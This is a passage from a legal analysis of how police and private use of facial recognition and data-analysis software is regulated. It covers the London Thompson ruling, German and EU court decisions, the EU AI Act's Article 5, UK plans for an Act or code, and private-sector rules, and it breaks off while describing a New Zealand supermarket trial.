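Ranking the same 1,000 hexagons by how fast crime is rising gives a second list of 250. Because of the "or", a hexagon needs to be on only one of the lists, so the total is 500 minus the number on both. If the lists are identical, the total is 250, or 25% of the area. If they share 100 hexagons, it is 400, and if they share none, it is 500, or 50%.

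The overlap could well be small. The policy's definition does not specify how to measure increases, and if the police use percentages, the second rule will favour quiet places that the first rule leaves out. A street that goes from two burglaries a year to six has a 200% increase, while a shopping street that goes from 5,000 offences to 5,200 has a 4% increase.

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated the coverage for the claimants, and the police replied with their own figures.

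| Estimate | Made by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | Utley | Share of the police district that could count as a crime hotspot |
| 85% | Utley | The same, plus places within 300 m of a hotspot |
| 62% | Utley, later | Share of roads, tracks, paths and roadsides in a hotspot (52%) or on an access route (10%) |
| 25% | Police | Share of London in a crime hotspot |
| 7.6% | Police | Share of London in a crime hotspot and physically usable for cameras |

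The police figure of 25% probably describes what the force does, and Utley's 47% what the policy permits. Chiswick explained that the force scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were and the number of days on which they occurred, and adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons. None of these measures rising crime. Ranking hexagons by this score alone selects a quarter of them, which matches the police figure. Utley's 47% is close to the maximum if the force also used the policy's second rule, on rising crime, which it could start doing without changing the policy.

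Utley's 85% figure is too high. A single hexagon with a 300-metre margin covers about 0.75 square kilometres, seven times the area of the hexagon itself, so scattered hotspots and their margins soon cover most of the map. But the policy allows cameras only on actual access routes within that margin, and Utley had also counted back gardens and the Thames. He corrected for much of this in his later figure.

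The 7.6% figure makes the rule look tighter than it is. It counts only land where the police could put a camera, which excludes places such as private buildings and rivers, but expresses that land as a share of the whole of London. On the police's figures, about 30% of the land in hotspots is usable (7.6 ÷ 25). If the rest of London is similar, a policy that let the police put cameras wherever they physically could would cover only about 30% of London by this measure.

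### Why the judges thought coverage irrelevant

The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They said he had examined one rule and ignored the others that affect where cameras go, such as the rules on watchlists and the proportionality assessment. They also saw no inherent link between the size of the area a policy covers and its legality. The coverage followed from the force's choice of the top quarter instead of, say, the top tenth, and the claimants had not challenged that choice.

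They were right that size alone settles nothing, because a rule can put cameras all over London and still leave officers nothing to decide.

Coverage still helps to show how far a rule narrows the choice. Even at 25%, nearly 4,000 hexagons are hotspots. The force carried out 130 deployments between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, under all three use cases, according to evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that took part in the case to advise on equality and rights. Somebody has to choose a few dozen places from thousands. The council's fraud team faced a similar choice when it had 5,000 eligible claimants and time to investigate 200.

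In London, a group chaired by a Deputy Assistant Commissioner considers bids for police resources and makes the first choice among eligible hotspots. The choice then passes to the authorising officer. The process is orderly and uses written applications, so a decision based on personal whim is unlikely. But the judges did not identify any rule for preferring one eligible hotspot to another.

The claimants' actual complaint was that the police could pick almost any busy place in London, but their evidence on this was weak because their solicitors had not asked Utley to study how busy the hotspots were. Chiswick gave figures showing that an average of 97 faces a minute passed the cameras at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, against fewer than nine in Thornton Heath, though both were hotspots. Tower Bridge, Knightsbridge and the Tate Modern were busy but did not qualify. The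 claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, also accepted that the police might be justified in using the cameras at football stadiums, which made it harder to argue that crowds were the problem.

### "Operational experience"

The police may identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". Squires argued that the last was too opaque and subjective for anyone to foresee how officers would use it.

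The judges disagreed because the experience has to show that the area ranks in the top quarter. They accepted the argument of the force's barrister, Anya Proops, that the phrase means the specialist knowledge of the force as a whole, which made it different from the constable's hunch in *Gillan and Quinton*. They also thought the public would expect the police to draw on their experience, and that no policy could list every way it might matter.

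The top-quarter requirement is the stronger part of this reasoning. Crime figures can disprove an officer's claim that a street is in the top quarter today. A claim about future crime is much harder to disprove, and because the definition joins its sources with "and/or", experience could be enough without any data. The ruling probably makes the policy a little stricter than its wording, since a commander who relied on one sergeant's feeling about a street would now depart from the meaning the force's own barrister gave the phrase.

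### How the rules fit together

Squires mainly argued that the policy did not connect the people on a watchlist with the place where the cameras were used. Someone who lived and committed crimes in south-west London could be on the list for cameras in the north-east.

The judges found more of a connection than he acknowledged. For each crime hotspot, the authorising officer approves the main types of offence, and two of the five categories of people depend on them. If the main offence is theft, the local command unit can list people it reasonably suspects of theft, but it cannot list someone on that ground if it suspects them only of fraud. The policy itself rules out little, because the officer can choose from 11 types of offence, including theft, violence, drugs, fraud and immigration offences. The limit depends on which types the officer approves for each place.

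The other three categories have no link to the place, as Proops accepted. They are people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under public protection arrangements. The judges answered that if a watchlist can be used to locate some people, adding others does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. The software scans each passer-by's face once, however long the list is.

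But a longer list gives the software more chances to mistake an innocent person for someone on it. The judges cited tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found about one false match for every 60,000 faces with a list of 1,000 people and one for every 6,000 with a list of 10,000. The London lists in the Commission's figures averaged 15,537 names. Adding people with no connection to the place therefore increases the risk of a false match for everyone else, and the ruling does not address this.

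The risk of a false alert is now small for any one person. The laboratory tested a similarity score of 0.6, and the force has required 0.64 since July 2024. From January to 10 October 2025 the force recorded 12 false alerts, four of which led to no contact with the person. By Big Brother Watch's count, it scanned 4.2 million faces in the whole of 2025. Passers-by still bear some risk, however slight, because of names that need not have been on that day's list.

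### Can an officer's own assessment limit the officer?

For the three categories with no link to the place, the judges relied on the policy's purpose of locating people and on its proportionality rules. An authorising officer must refuse a disproportionate deployment. The officer asks whether it is likely to achieve a permitted objective, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether it strikes a fair balance. The policy explains that schools, clinics, places of worship and polling stations are sensitive, that cameras may deter people from joining a protest, and that a deployment that affects more people is less likely to be proportionate.

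Squires called this a statement of the law with a request to follow it. The judges replied that the guidance was practical, structured and covered the situations officers would face. The High Court's press summary describes the assessment, together with the possibility of refusing or changing a deployment, as a real and effective safeguard.

The Court of Appeal's 2020 ruling gives Squires some support. South Wales officers already had to satisfy the strict necessity test in the Data Protection Act, and this was not enough. Relying on proportionality at the legality stage is also somewhat circular. If the limit on an official's discretion is an instruction to decide proportionately, he decides for himself whether he has kept within it.

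The guidance limits officers most in sensitive places, where its instructions are specific, and least on the high streets where the police often want to use the cameras. If an officer wants to put cameras outside a mosque on a Friday, the policy tells him that the place is sensitive and why, and he has to record his reasons, so a court can later see whether he considered the point. On an ordinary shopping street in a hotspot, none of the policy's examples applies. The officer has to weigh the likely arrests against the privacy of perhaps 13,000 passers-by, and two careful officers could reach opposite answers without either breaking a rule. Nearly all the limits on officers there come from the hotspot rule and the watchlist categories.

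As another check, the policy requires different officers to apply for and authorise a deployment. Commanders must also keep logs and stop a deployment that is no longer necessary and proportionate, though they and the other officers all work for the same force.

### Evidence of what the police did

The force scanned 1,707,194 faces in its 130 deployments, an average of about 13,000 per deployment. The watchlists ranged from 13,419 to 19,199 names, while the longest combined list in the Cardiff case had 919. On average, the force positively identified 0.06% of the people on a list, or about nine people per deployment. The highest rate was 0.16%, and in at least one deployment the force identified nobody.

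Squires also pointed to records from April 2023 to December 2024 in which some watchlists had the same number of names. He asked the judges to infer that the force was taking the same list to different places in the hope that somebody on it would walk past. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain the matching numbers in lists of that size. But they did not decide the point because the claimants had not properly pleaded it, and said that in any case it would concern how the police applied the policy, not whether the policy was adequate as law.

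Caution was justified because most of that period came before the new policy and the judges had no evidence about who was on the lists. If the force has reused a list on a later day since the new policy took effect, it may also have broken its own rule to delete watchlists within 24 hours. Someone could bring a separate claim over that under the principles in *Lumba*.

Practice does seem to bear on legality. Lord Sumption's test is whether the scope of a power is "in practice" dependent on the will of those who use it. In *Gillan and Quinton* the Strasbourg court relied on the number of searches to show how little the rules constrained officers. If the police used nearly identical lists of 15,000 people all over London, that would suggest the rules linking people to places had little effect.

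The judges were not entirely consistent about this either. They called Chiswick's footfall evidence "powerful", although it was largely about where the police had actually put the cameras.

### Did the ruling narrow *Bridges*?

In 2020 the Court of Appeal objected that the South Wales rules left "too much discretion" to individual officers. In *Thompson*, Holgate and Farbey treat broad discretion as relevant only if it allows arbitrary decisions. This follows the test in *Gallagher*, which Squires, representing the claimants, accepted was the right one.

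Holgate and Farbey's reading fits the Court of Appeal's decision on watchlists, which accepted the broad category "suspected of an offence". It fits less well with that court's decision on places. The appeal judges suggested requiring the police to have reason to think the people they want will be at the location. The London policy requires this in use case C but not at crime hotspots. Holgate and Farbey correctly note that neither court in *Bridges* had treated such a requirement as necessary, since the appeal judges offered it only as an example.

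A policy could let the police put everyone with a criminal conviction on a watchlist and place cameras in any street where somebody had reported a crime in the past year. Both rules would be objective, and anyone could check whether the police had followed them. A judge asking whether officers had too much discretion could still say that they were free to go almost anywhere with a list of millions, but one looking only for arbitrariness would find it harder to object and would probably leave the matter to proportionality. A Divisional Court cannot overrule the Court of Appeal, so for now the focus on arbitrariness is an interpretation of *Bridges* that appeal judges could reject.

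### What the claim left out

William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, wrote on the media law blog Inforrm that the claimants had framed their case surprisingly narrowly. He cited the legal academic Daragh Murray's point that the court never considered whether the cameras were necessary. The claimants also did not ask the court whether the police needed all those types of offence. The judges explained that the claimants had chosen to challenge only the policy's legality.

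Page also criticises how the court dealt with discrimination. Squires suggested that the police might use the cameras more in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges found the point "no more than faintly asserted". They accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legality test. The policy tells authorising officers to consider whether a deployment will particularly affect one group, but Page doubts that this would prevent a discriminatory choice of location. The claimants did not rely on the equality duty, although an argument under it succeeded in *Bridges* and might have made the police produce evidence in this case.

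His third criticism concerns permanent cameras. The judges declined to consider them because that would mean speculating about the future, yet in the same paragraph they described the Croydon cameras as already installed. It would have been fairer to say that the case was not about them. Static cameras might well be hard to fit within the policy, which relies on an officer deciding that each deployment is proportionate. According to SC Media, the new cameras for the West End and Soho will go on structures such as lampposts, and staff will monitor them remotely.

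Some of the missing evidence may be impossible to recover. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who research the use of AI in policing, point out that because the police delete watchlists after each operation, nobody outside the force can systematically check how officers compiled them or whom the cameras missed. They want an independent regulator that can intervene in practice as well as review policies.

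The judges refused to examine how the force was deploying facial recognition. Their judgment therefore does not support the claim by Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, that it "confirms that we are deploying this technology responsibly and with care". Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Ball that the court's narrow approach was defensible in public law but frustrating, because it left campaigners unsure where they could raise their wider concerns.

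### The appeal

Thompson said on the day of the ruling that he planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it. Carlo told Computer Weekly that the appeal would seek strict protections for innocent people and try to limit the cameras to the most serious cases. The second aim goes beyond the case they argued, since a court applying the legality test can require clear categories but would not normally choose them. To achieve it, the claimants would probably need a proportionality argument, and appeal judges are often reluctant to hear one that the lower court never considered.

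The Court of Appeal does not appear to have given a decision by early December 2026, so the ruling stands. The policy may have changed by the time the court decides. *Live Facial Recognition, Human Rights and the Justice System*, a note on the case by the law firm TV Edwards, describes the 2024 version as still in operation with some changes, and the government's planned law could replace much of the framework that the judges examined.

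## What legislation must settle and what a code may add

The Metropolitan Police decided for itself that it may use its cameras to look for people suspected of theft. English courts accept this because the legality test requires published rules that limit officials but largely leaves open who writes them. German and EU law reserve some of these choices for the legislature. The British government now has to decide how many such choices to settle in its planned Act.

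### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought a data analysis platform from the American software company Palantir. The platform, called hessenDATA, links police databases that had been separate. The state government argued that scattered records let warning signs go unnoticed, citing problems with the flow of information during the murders committed by the neo-Nazi group NSU.

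Hesse's parliament gave the platform its own legal basis in 2018, a year after the purchase. Section 25a of the state's police Act allowed automated analysis of stored personal data in "justified individual cases", to avert a danger or as a precaution against serious crime. Hamburg adopted almost the same wording in 2019 but had not yet used the power.

In Hesse, 2,099 people had access to the platform by the end of 2022. They used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them precautionary. The platform drew on case files, which also name witnesses, people who report crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry argued that nobody in those files was "uninvolved", because a person became involved as soon as the police recorded anything about them.

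Eleven people challenged the two Acts. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on their complaints in *Automated data analysis* (2023), which deals only with the precautionary power. The court held that this power breached the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. Neither Act put any real limit on the data or the methods, so the police could build a comprehensive profile of a person with a single click.

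Such a wide power is lawful in Germany only if there is an "identifiable danger". The police need specific facts indicating what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. The incident must also threaten something as important as life, liberty or the security of the state. The two Acts required much less. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its own, under strict conditions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest.

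A legislature can still let the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, but it must then narrow the power and write the main limits itself.

| Subject | What the Act must contain | What the administration may specify and publish |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the platform | The datasets police may link and how far they may do so automatically. If the list is not complete, the Act must provide for general criteria in delegated legislation. | Criteria for the remaining datasets |
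| Data from bugged homes and remote searches of devices | A ban on using it for precautionary analysis | How to label and separate it |
| Access | A rule that only specific, qualified officers may use the platform, on the grounds in the Act | Technical details |
| Method | An explicit ban on self-learning systems, and basic limits on automation | The detailed design of the analysis |
| Results | Any exclusion meant to make the power less intrusive, such as a ban on scoring how dangerous a person is | The detailed design of the analysis |

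Hamburg's lawmakers replaced "data analysis", the term used in their draft and in Hesse's Act, with "data interpretation" to indicate that self-learning algorithms would not evaluate people. The judges found no significant difference between the two terms.

The court judged the powers by what the Acts permitted, so careful police practice did not save the Acts either. Hesse gave officers different access rights according to their roles, and its ministry described checks before every analysis. Both states also argued that the police did not do everything the wording allowed, and that the technology did not yet make it possible.

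The English Court of Appeal was more trusting in 2020. It gave weight to South Wales Police's automatic deletion of unmatched faces, although the force's documents only described the practice, and it refused to consider possible future uses of the cameras. Under the German approach, the deletion would have counted for little until a law, or published rules made under a law, required it.

The German judges let the administration fill in organisational and technical details because these need frequent updating. But the Act must oblige the authorities to set general criteria for individual cases, keep reliable records and publish the criteria in a form that the legislature specifies. Courts normally clarify such rules when people challenge decisions, but this rarely happens with data analysis because people do not know that the police have analysed their data. If the criteria are published,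 data protection officers can at least check the police against them. The police in Hesse always assumed that certain kinds of crime would lead to more, but the judges could not examine this practice closely because the police had not published how they worked.

This reasoning fits the council's fraud software better than a marked van with cameras on the roof. A benefit claimant does not see the software score her records and may never find out unless her payments stop.

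The ruling requires an Act to exclude self-learning systems only if the Act lets the police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, so it does not ban AI from German policing. The judges left open how detailed an Act must be if it allows analysis only once such a danger exists. They were applying the German constitution, mainly its principle of proportionality, so the ruling has little direct weight in a British court. In Germany it had an effect beyond the two states the same day, when Bavaria's interior minister promised to write a legal basis for his state's own analysis system into its police Act, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

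### Criteria that a machine can change

The German judges discussed the dangers of self-learning systems by citing a case about air passengers that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had decided eight months earlier. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's computers check passengers against databases and against "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme.

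The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the Passenger Name Record Directive, but only by reading it narrowly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, like the Convention, requires a legal basis for any limit on a right. For the CJEU, this means that the measure permitting an interference must itself define how far the interference goes. Its wording may be open enough to adapt to new circumstances, and judges may make it more precise by interpretation.

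The judges held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if the machine can change them, so the units may not use self-learning systems that can alter the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The judges were also concerned that if nobody can work out why a program picked out a passenger, the passenger cannot effectively challenge the result in court. When officers reviewed the people whom the automated check flagged in 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six were false matches.

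The court narrowed other parts of the scheme in the same way. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, explains that the units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have issued alerts about. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), a member state also cannot extend the scheme to all flights within the EU unless it faces a real terrorist threat.

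The phrase "without human intervention or review" leaves room for software that learns from data during development and then stays fixed. If the council trains its fraud software on old cases, a manager approves the result, and nothing changes until the next annual review, somebody has set the criteria in advance. The judges' concern about remedies would still count against a score that nobody can explain. If the software instead adjusts itself every night to the previous day's flags, nobody has set its criteria in advance. The ruling does not apply to a British council, but Parliament could adopt the same limit in one sentence.

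### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, regulates live facial recognition directly. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places unless this is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
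- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence on a list that includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

The police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law specifying which purposes and offences it covers and how the police apply for permission. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results.

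Police in an EU country may not use live facial recognition unless that country passes a law allowing it, whereas police in Britain can carry on using it under their common law powers and their own policies even if Parliament passes no law.

Article 5 would also rule out much of what the London policy allows. The Metropolitan Police could not put someone on a watchlist just because they were suspected of shoplifting, or put cameras in a street just because its crime rate was high. The force's own officers could not authorise the deployment.

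Liberty wants Britain to follow this model, with independent authorisation and a short list of purposes set in legislation. But the value of prior authorisation depends on how well requests are scrutinised. The Home Secretary apparently never refused to confirm a section 44 search authorisation, and a judge who hears only from the police might not refuse many either. Article 5 also covers only real-time use, and the AI Act's separate rules for searches of recorded images are less strict.

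### The British plan

In July 2025 Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced that the government would create a legal framework for police facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. The consultation opened on 4 December 2025. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in her launch statement that the government wanted to support the technology's "adoption with a clearer legal framework" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement*, 2025), so the plan is meant to encourage police use as well as limit it.

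The Home Office's *Options assessment* lists questions for the framework to settle, including how serious a harm must be to justify the intrusion and when the police may search images in other government databases. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The Home Office had promised in *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, but the government took almost nine months. The consultation received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

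In its response of 4 November, the Home Office proposed a statutory framework with "specific powers and obligations" for the bodies that use these technologies. The framework would cover the police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or for certain safeguarding work. The government will write the police code in consultation with a new oversight body, which will take over the functions of the existing ones. A separate code will cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime.

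The Home Office also said that the Act itself will require police use to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. This resembles the limit the Court of Appeal suggested in 2020, but "could be present" is much weaker than reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist will be there. With watchlists as long as London's, an officer could honestly believe this in almost any busy place. Unless the Act uses stricter words or limits who may be on the list, this rule will add little to what the Metropolitan Police already does.

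The oversight body's strongest power will be to ask a court for an injunction that stops a force from using the technology. A judge will need to know which rule the force has broken, so the usefulness of this power depends on the duty the Act imposes. If the Act only obliges forces to have regard to the code, a force that departs from it for a good reason has broken no rule, and the oversight body will probably have no case. If the Act obliges forces to comply with the code, any departure could be a breach.

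The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, published seven questions about the plan on 17 November. The first was which governance, accountability and oversight mechanisms would be in the Act and which in the code. He also asked:

- what the measures of necessity and proportionality will be
- who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable
- what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice
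- how national technical and operational standards will emerge
- how anyone will enforce compliance by businesses
- whether the oversight body will have enough resources

Several of these depend on the answer to his first question. For instance, a definition of necessity in the Act would bind the oversight body and the courts, whereas the government could loosen a definition in the code without passing another Act.

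The Bill that will contain the framework does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. In May, Sarah Jones said in a written answer that the Police Reform Bill would introduce the framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). She had been asked whether she would ask every force to publish consistent data on its use of the cameras, which the German judges would probably have wanted. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the Bill. The Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November. Its *New inquiry* (2026) asks about the proposals in the government's earlier White Paper and does not mention a Bill. The committee is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027 and asks, among other things, what governance would keep police use of technology proportionate.

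### The Information Commissioner's code

The planned framework probably won't cover the council's fraud software, which scores claims and does not recognise faces. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the new law to cover any tool that public bodies use for law enforcement to classify people, profile them or infer things about them, and specifically mentions local authorities. There is also no general AI law to fill the gap. The 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, did not include an AI bill (Joe Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

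The main rules for software like the council's are in data protection law. In June 2025 the ICO announced that it planned to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The legal basis is section 124A of the Data Protection Act 2018, which was added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It allows a minister to make regulations that require the ICO to write a code on a particular kind of data processing.

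The ICO must consult on a code, assess its likely effects and normally have a panel consider a draft. A minister then lays the code before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to reject it.

The rules on automated decisions are already split between different kinds of law. The legislation gives people a right to human intervention when a significant decision about them was made without meaningful human involvement. Ministers may make regulations that define meaningful involvement, and the code could give practical advice, such as how much time and authority a reviewer needs. If the council's staff approved each flag in four seconds, the code might help a court decide whether anyone had really reviewed it.

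Breaching a data protection code does not by itself make an organisation liable, but a court must take the code into account if it is relevant to the case. The Surveillance Camera Code is slightly weaker, because a court may choose whether to take it into account. The ICO's code would also apply to private companies, because data protection law applies to them.

### An Act or a code

The best argument for an Act is that elected politicians would decide whom the police can look for. In an interview on the day of the government's response, Sarah Jones said she would not expect the police to use facial recognition to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Most people probably agree with her. But a driver who ignores a court fine for long enough can end up with a warrant, and both the College of Policing's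 guidance and the London policy allow forces to look for people wanted by the courts. Parliament could exclude unpaid fines by amending a Bill that listed the offences, whereas members can usually only accept or reject a code as a whole.

However, an Act does not guarantee limits on discretion. Hesse's parliament voted for section 25a, which left the police almost free to choose their data and methods. The British Parliament voted for section 44, which allowed searches of people without suspicion. Democratic approval may even make a vague power worse by giving it a legitimacy that its wording does not justify.

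Acts are also more stable. The Home Office changed its detention policy twice without a vote in Parliament, and a police force can add a category to its watchlist policy just as easily. This stability becomes a problem if Parliament gets the rule wrong. Section 44, for example, remained on the statute book for about two years after the Strasbourg court ruled against it. British courts can quash a code or a police policy, but they can only declare an Act incompatible with the Convention, and it stays in force until Parliament changes it.

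That difference matters when people cite the German ruling as a model for Britain. The Federal Constitutional Court can void an Act, so detailed legislation gives German judges more to examine and, if necessary, remove. In Britain, a watchlist category as wide as the South Wales one would be harder to remove if it were written into an Act.

Whether an Act is also better for enforcement, as is usually said, depends on which duties it creates. It has to set up the oversight body, give it powers and oblige the police to follow the code, but it need not contain the details that the body enforces. A short Act with a strict duty to comply would bind the police more tightly than a long Act under which they only had to have regard to its principles.

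British experience only partly supports the argument that codes are quick to write and revise. After the 2020 *Bridges* ruling, the revised Surveillance Camera Code took 17 months to come into force. The government has not published a Bill in the 17 months or so since Yvette Cooper announced the new framework. The Metropolitan Police rewrote its own policy in about six months. A code is therefore faster than an Act, but a force that needs a new rule within a month will still have to write its own.

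Codes are better than Acts for setting technical detail. The similarity score that triggers an alert is specific to a force's current software, so an Act that fixed the score could be out of date after the next upgrade. Parliament could instead require the police to keep false alerts below a certain rate and to test for bias, and leave the code to specify how.

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked for a light-touch framework. His *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* recommends codifying principles, purposes, activities and technologies. A fixed list of technologies would soon be out of date, so he also wants Parliament to be able to add new ones.

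The German division seems a sensible guide to the rest. If changing a rule would let the police look for different people or use different data, the rule belongs in the Act. If the change would only affect how accurately or safely the police do what Parliament has already allowed, a code is enough. On this basis the Act should contain the purposes, the categories of people on watchlists, who authorises a deployment and how long the police may keep data. The code could cover signs, training, testing methods and record formats.

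The hardest case may be photographs that the state already holds for other reasons. If the police can search passport pictures, most adults become searchable, including people who have never been arrested. Gikay (2026) proposes tiers of authorisation, based on risk, for searching databases held outside law enforcement. Under the German ruling, the legislature could not leave the basic choice of databases to the police. In Britain, a clear published policy might satisfy the legality test, so a police force could end up writing the rule unless the Act deals with passport photographs.

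## Private companies under voluntary frameworks and codes

A supermarket can compare its customers' faces with photographs of known thieves without an Act that allows it to or a published policy on whom it looks for. It only has to obey the laws that restrict it. The legality test does not directly limit the discretion of shops, banks or AI companies.

### Why companies do not need permission

In *R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings* (1994), Mr Justice Laws explained the difference between private and public bodies. Somerset's councillors had voted to ban stag hunting on council land in the Quantock Hills, largely because they thought it cruel. Laws held that a private landowner could have banned it for any reason, because private people may do whatever the law does not prohibit, but a public body needs a legal justification for everything it does. The council's powers over its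 land did not cover enforcing the councillors' moral views. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 1995 on narrower grounds.

English judges have sometimes treated the state like a private person. When Malone went to the High Court in 1979 to challenge the tapping of his telephone, Sir Robert Megarry reasoned that the tapping needed no special authority because no law forbade it. The 1984 Strasbourg ruling in his case ended that approach wherever Convention rights are at stake.

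Working for a public body does not normally bring a company under the test either. In *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), the council paid a private company to look after an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a care home. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the company was not exercising a public function. Parliament reversed the result for publicly arranged care a year later, but the decision shows that judges can be reluctant to extend section 6 of the Human Rights Act to contractors.

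The legality test does not apply to private companies, and the usual justification is that they have less power over people than the state. A customer who dislikes a shop's cameras can go to another shop, but nobody can choose a different police force. This is less convincing if every supermarket in a small town uses the same cameras, or if a person needs a bank account to receive wages. Such cases are good reasons for Parliament to regulate companies, but they do not bring companies within the test.

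### The state's duty to protect people from companies

Article 8 also obliges states to protect people's private lives from interference by private parties. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to a private company's monitoring of an employee. Bărbulescu worked in sales and had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at the company's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for just over a week. When he denied using the account for private purposes, it produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée. It dismissed him for breaking its rule against personal use of its computers.

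He lost in the Romanian courts but won in Strasbourg by eleven votes to six. According to the Council of Europe's summary, *ECHR*, the national authorities had not adequately protected his privacy. The Romanian judges had not established whether the company warned him in advance that it might read the content of his messages. The Strasbourg court also expected national judges to consider how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and what the employee suffered as a result.

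Several of these points, especially advance warning, resemble the legality test. But the company was not a party to the Strasbourg case and owed him nothing under the judgment. Romania had to pay €1,365 towards his legal costs.

The court's ruling in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) showed how much weaker this protection is. A supermarket that was losing stock installed both visible and hidden cameras but told staff only about the visible ones. After ten days of hidden filming, it dismissed 14 workers for theft.

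The employer had filmed without giving the notice that Spanish law required. The Strasbourg court still found no violation of Article 8, by fourteen votes to three. According to ECHRCaseLaw, it relied on the Spanish courts' careful balancing of the two sides' rights and gave weight to the reasonable suspicion of theft. Northeastern Law's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees' Privacy* (2019) adds that Spain had stayed within its "margin of appreciation", the latitude that the court allows national authorities.

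If the police had hidden the cameras and ignored a legal duty to give notice, the filming would not have been in accordance with the law, and the cashiers would have won without any balancing. Because a company hid the cameras, the missing notice was only one factor in the balancing.

In England, people usually bring such disputes to court as claims for misuse of private information. Courts are public authorities under section 6, so they must take Article 8 into account when deciding them. In *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), the law firm CMS expects the reasoning in *Thompson*, the London facial recognition case, to influence claims against companies, and advises companies to be specific about how they use the technology.

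Publishing a clear policy is sensible advice for private companies, but only part of the reasoning behind it carries over to them. A shop with such a policy will find it easier to show that it treated a customer fairly, but a shop without one does not automatically lose, because a private claim has no separate legality stage.

### Data protection law and contracts

Private people and companies may normally do anything the law does not forbid. Data protection law reverses this rule for personal data, which puts a company in a position closer to that of a public body. The company may process personal data only on one of a fixed list of legal grounds, and it needs a further ground for biometric data that identifies people.

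In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, a private operator of leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record staff attendance. The company had processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 centres. It could have used ID cards or fobs instead, and had not offered staff a clear alternative to the scans.

Serco's rule was probably clear enough to pass a legality test, because it applied to all the staff and left managers little to decide, but it failed on necessity and proportionality. Data protection law limits discretion to some extent, because a company must decide its purposes in advance and tell people what they are. But a shop that tells customers it uses cameras "to prevent crime" can still leave its security guards wide discretion over whose photographs go into the system.

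Contracts can be more specific than voluntary codes. In South Wales, the software contract limited a watchlist to 2,000 images. A buyer could also require its supplier to delete customers' data, hand over test results or give notice before changing the model.

The weakness is that the people whose faces the software scans are not parties to the contract. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, they can enforce a term if the contract says they can, or if the term is meant to benefit them, unless the parties intended otherwise. Commercial contracts often exclude the Act. If a supplier keeps data for longer than it promised, the buyer can sue but may prefer not to.

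### New Zealand's code and the supermarket trial

New Zealand has already adopted the kind of binding code for businesses that Britain plans. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the country's Privacy Commissioner spent four years consulting on and developing the code, and an inquiry into a major retailer's use of facial recognition influenced it.

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket co-operative, tested live facial recognition in 25 stores for about seven months in 2024. Each store kept its own watchlist of people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways there, and did not share it with other stores. Staff could not list anyone under 18 or anyone they considered vulnerable. Two trained employees had to check each match before anyone acted on it.

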